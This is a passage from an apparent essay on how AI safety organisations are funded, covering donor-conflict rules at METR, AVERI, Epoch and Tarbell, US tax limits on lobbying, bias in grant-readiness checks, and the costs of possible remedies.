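| METR | Assesses models and the risks at companies that build them | No company money, and no gifts from staff of companies building the most advanced models | December 2026 |
| AVERI | Promotes independent safety audits | Accepts gifts from current and former staff below executive level | January 2026 |
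| Epoch AI | Publishes data on AI progress | Accepts contracts from companies, seeks full editorial control and discloses sponsors | November 2026 |
| Tarbell Center | Trains and funds journalists | No money from companies developing the most advanced models, or from their staff | March 2026 |

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company employees. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once said it was open to such gifts if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. It now refuses any gift made by AI company employees or at their direction, and METR's *Why donate?* repeats the ban. The ban probably makes hiring harder, since Barnes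 had said that fundraising limited it. METR also still relies on companies for free use of their models, which they could withdraw.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, made the opposite choice and accepts donations from AI company staff. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The two rules suit different jobs, since AVERI is a think tank that expects other firms to do most of the auditing, while METR publishes assessments of particular companies. If METR took donations from those companies' staff, they might stop giving after a bad assessment.

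Epoch usually publishes its work but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it has more money if AI grows quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This gives Epoch a small financial interest in the AI progress it measures.

The Tarbell Center refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, which makes its ban on gifts from company staff harder to evade. In September 2026 it also returned $28,650 it had raised through the intermediary Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister trading firm.

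A ban on industry money doesn't exclude donors who oppose the industry. In 2025 a Tarbell-funded journalist reported for NBC News on OpenAI's legal threats against its critics. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained that one group in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also helped fund Tarbell. Tarbell says its funders have no say over coverage. But because the disclosure came late, OpenAI could draw attention to the funding and away from the threats.

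### Why foundations struggle to pay for lobbying

Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity, but a charity may do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. A social welfare organisation, another kind of nonprofit, may lobby without limit and do some campaign work, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

A private foundation, which usually holds the money of one family or company, faces tighter rules than an ordinary charity. It can't fund campaigns, and it owes a penalty tax on money it gives specifically for lobbying. It can support a social welfare organisation's other work if it tracks how the money is spent. It can also give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. Foundations often find it simpler to avoid anything close to politics.

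Most donor-advised funds don't pay for lobbying. So an Anthropic employee who wants AI development to stop can't easily use money already in such an account to lobby for a ban, whatever Anthropic thinks of the idea.

Kim argues that individuals should fill the gap with their own money. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a charity. Federal rules exclude the first 0.5% of income ($25,000) from the deduction and let the donor save 35% of the rest:

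$975,000 × 0.35 = $341,250.

The gift costs the donor $658,750. A lobbying group would get only that amount for the same personal cost, so each dollar it receives has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar to the charity to match it. Kim thinks it does. She compares the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest social welfare organisation in AI safety. Comparing a whole industry with a single group exaggerates the gap, but it is probably still very large.

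She initially found only three policy grants among the 158 grants Coefficient made in 2025. A reader named several others, and she replied that her main concern was groups that can lobby freely. Coefficient had funded at least one such group, giving $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. Another reader pointed out that charities such as PauseAI US, which foundations can legally support, are also short of money. Legal limits therefore explain only part of the funding gap, and funders' doubts about advocacy must explain some of the rest.

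### How readiness favours familiar work

Even a funder with no financial interest in AI can end up with a narrow pool, much as deadlines for highway money favoured resurfacing. The readiness scale requires a feasible first experiment, confirmed access to models and an organisation able to receive payment. Each requirement is sensible, but a campaign for a treaty has no first experiment, and a researcher abroad may have no organisation to receive the money. Getting a company's consent can also delay an audit of its internal safeguards for months, whereas a test of a public model can start immediately.

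Familiar people also take less time to check. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" when he already knew the applicant. Several of the large grants Coefficient Giving made after speeding up its process went to groups it knew, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. New groups can also be funded quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, but the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, holds a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and an unknown founder would have needed far more checking.

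Small disadvantages compound over several steps. Suppose a quarter of the example funder's 160 proposals are unusual but just as good as the others. Ordinary proposals have a 76% chance of passing each of four checks, and unusual ones have a 60% chance. About 40 of the 120 ordinary proposals pass all four (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33), but only five of the 40 unusual ones do (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Unusual work falls from a quarter of the proposals to a ninth of the pool, and a grantmaker who looked at any single check might not notice a problem.

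### What the remedies cost

The example funder could reserve a tenth of its money, $6 million, for work that its usual process would probably reject. That pays for four grants of $1.5 million each. If they are half as valuable as the grants they replace, the whole programme loses 5% of its value. Staff time may be the bigger loss. If each approval takes twice the usual 90 hours, the four grants need an extra 360 hours, more than a month's work for all three grantmakers.

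A cheaper version is to choose two of the twelve regrantors from people who disagree with the funder, including one who thinks AI development should stop. They would control up to $1 million and add little to the staff's workload. The funder should define "unusual" before it sees any proposals, for instance by excluding anything a large AI safety funder already supports. Otherwise grantmakers under pressure to spend the reserve may fill it with ordinary projects.

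Reviewers from outside the field can catch mistakes that insiders share. A specialist in language processing might notice that a proposed method already exists. Paying outsiders $150 an hour (an assumed rate) for four hours on each of 50 proposals would cost $30,000. Some outsiders would reject sound projects because they don't believe advanced AI is dangerous, so the funder could let them send a rejected proposal back for a second look but not give them a veto.

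Disclosure is easier. An organisation could publish the share of its income that comes from people who work at AI companies or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, without naming small donors. Readers could judge its work with that in mind, and critics couldn't present the connection as a secret. But the organisation would still depend on the same people for next year's funding.

A separate fund for auditors could reduce that dependence. Donors would pay in cash several years ahead, and independent trustees would choose the recipients. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, supporting an organisation of that size for five years would cost $32.5 million, more than half of the example funder's money, so the funder would need partners. METR already accepts money from pooled funds, but it would have to decide whether its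 ban covers employees' gifts that somebody else directs. The trustees would also have a lot of power, because an auditor they turned down might struggle to find money elsewhere.

A law requiring every AI company to submit to independent audits would come closer to what Wenar wants. The example funder could pay researchers to work out how such a law should operate, but most of the money to lobby for it would have to come from donors who give up the tax deduction.
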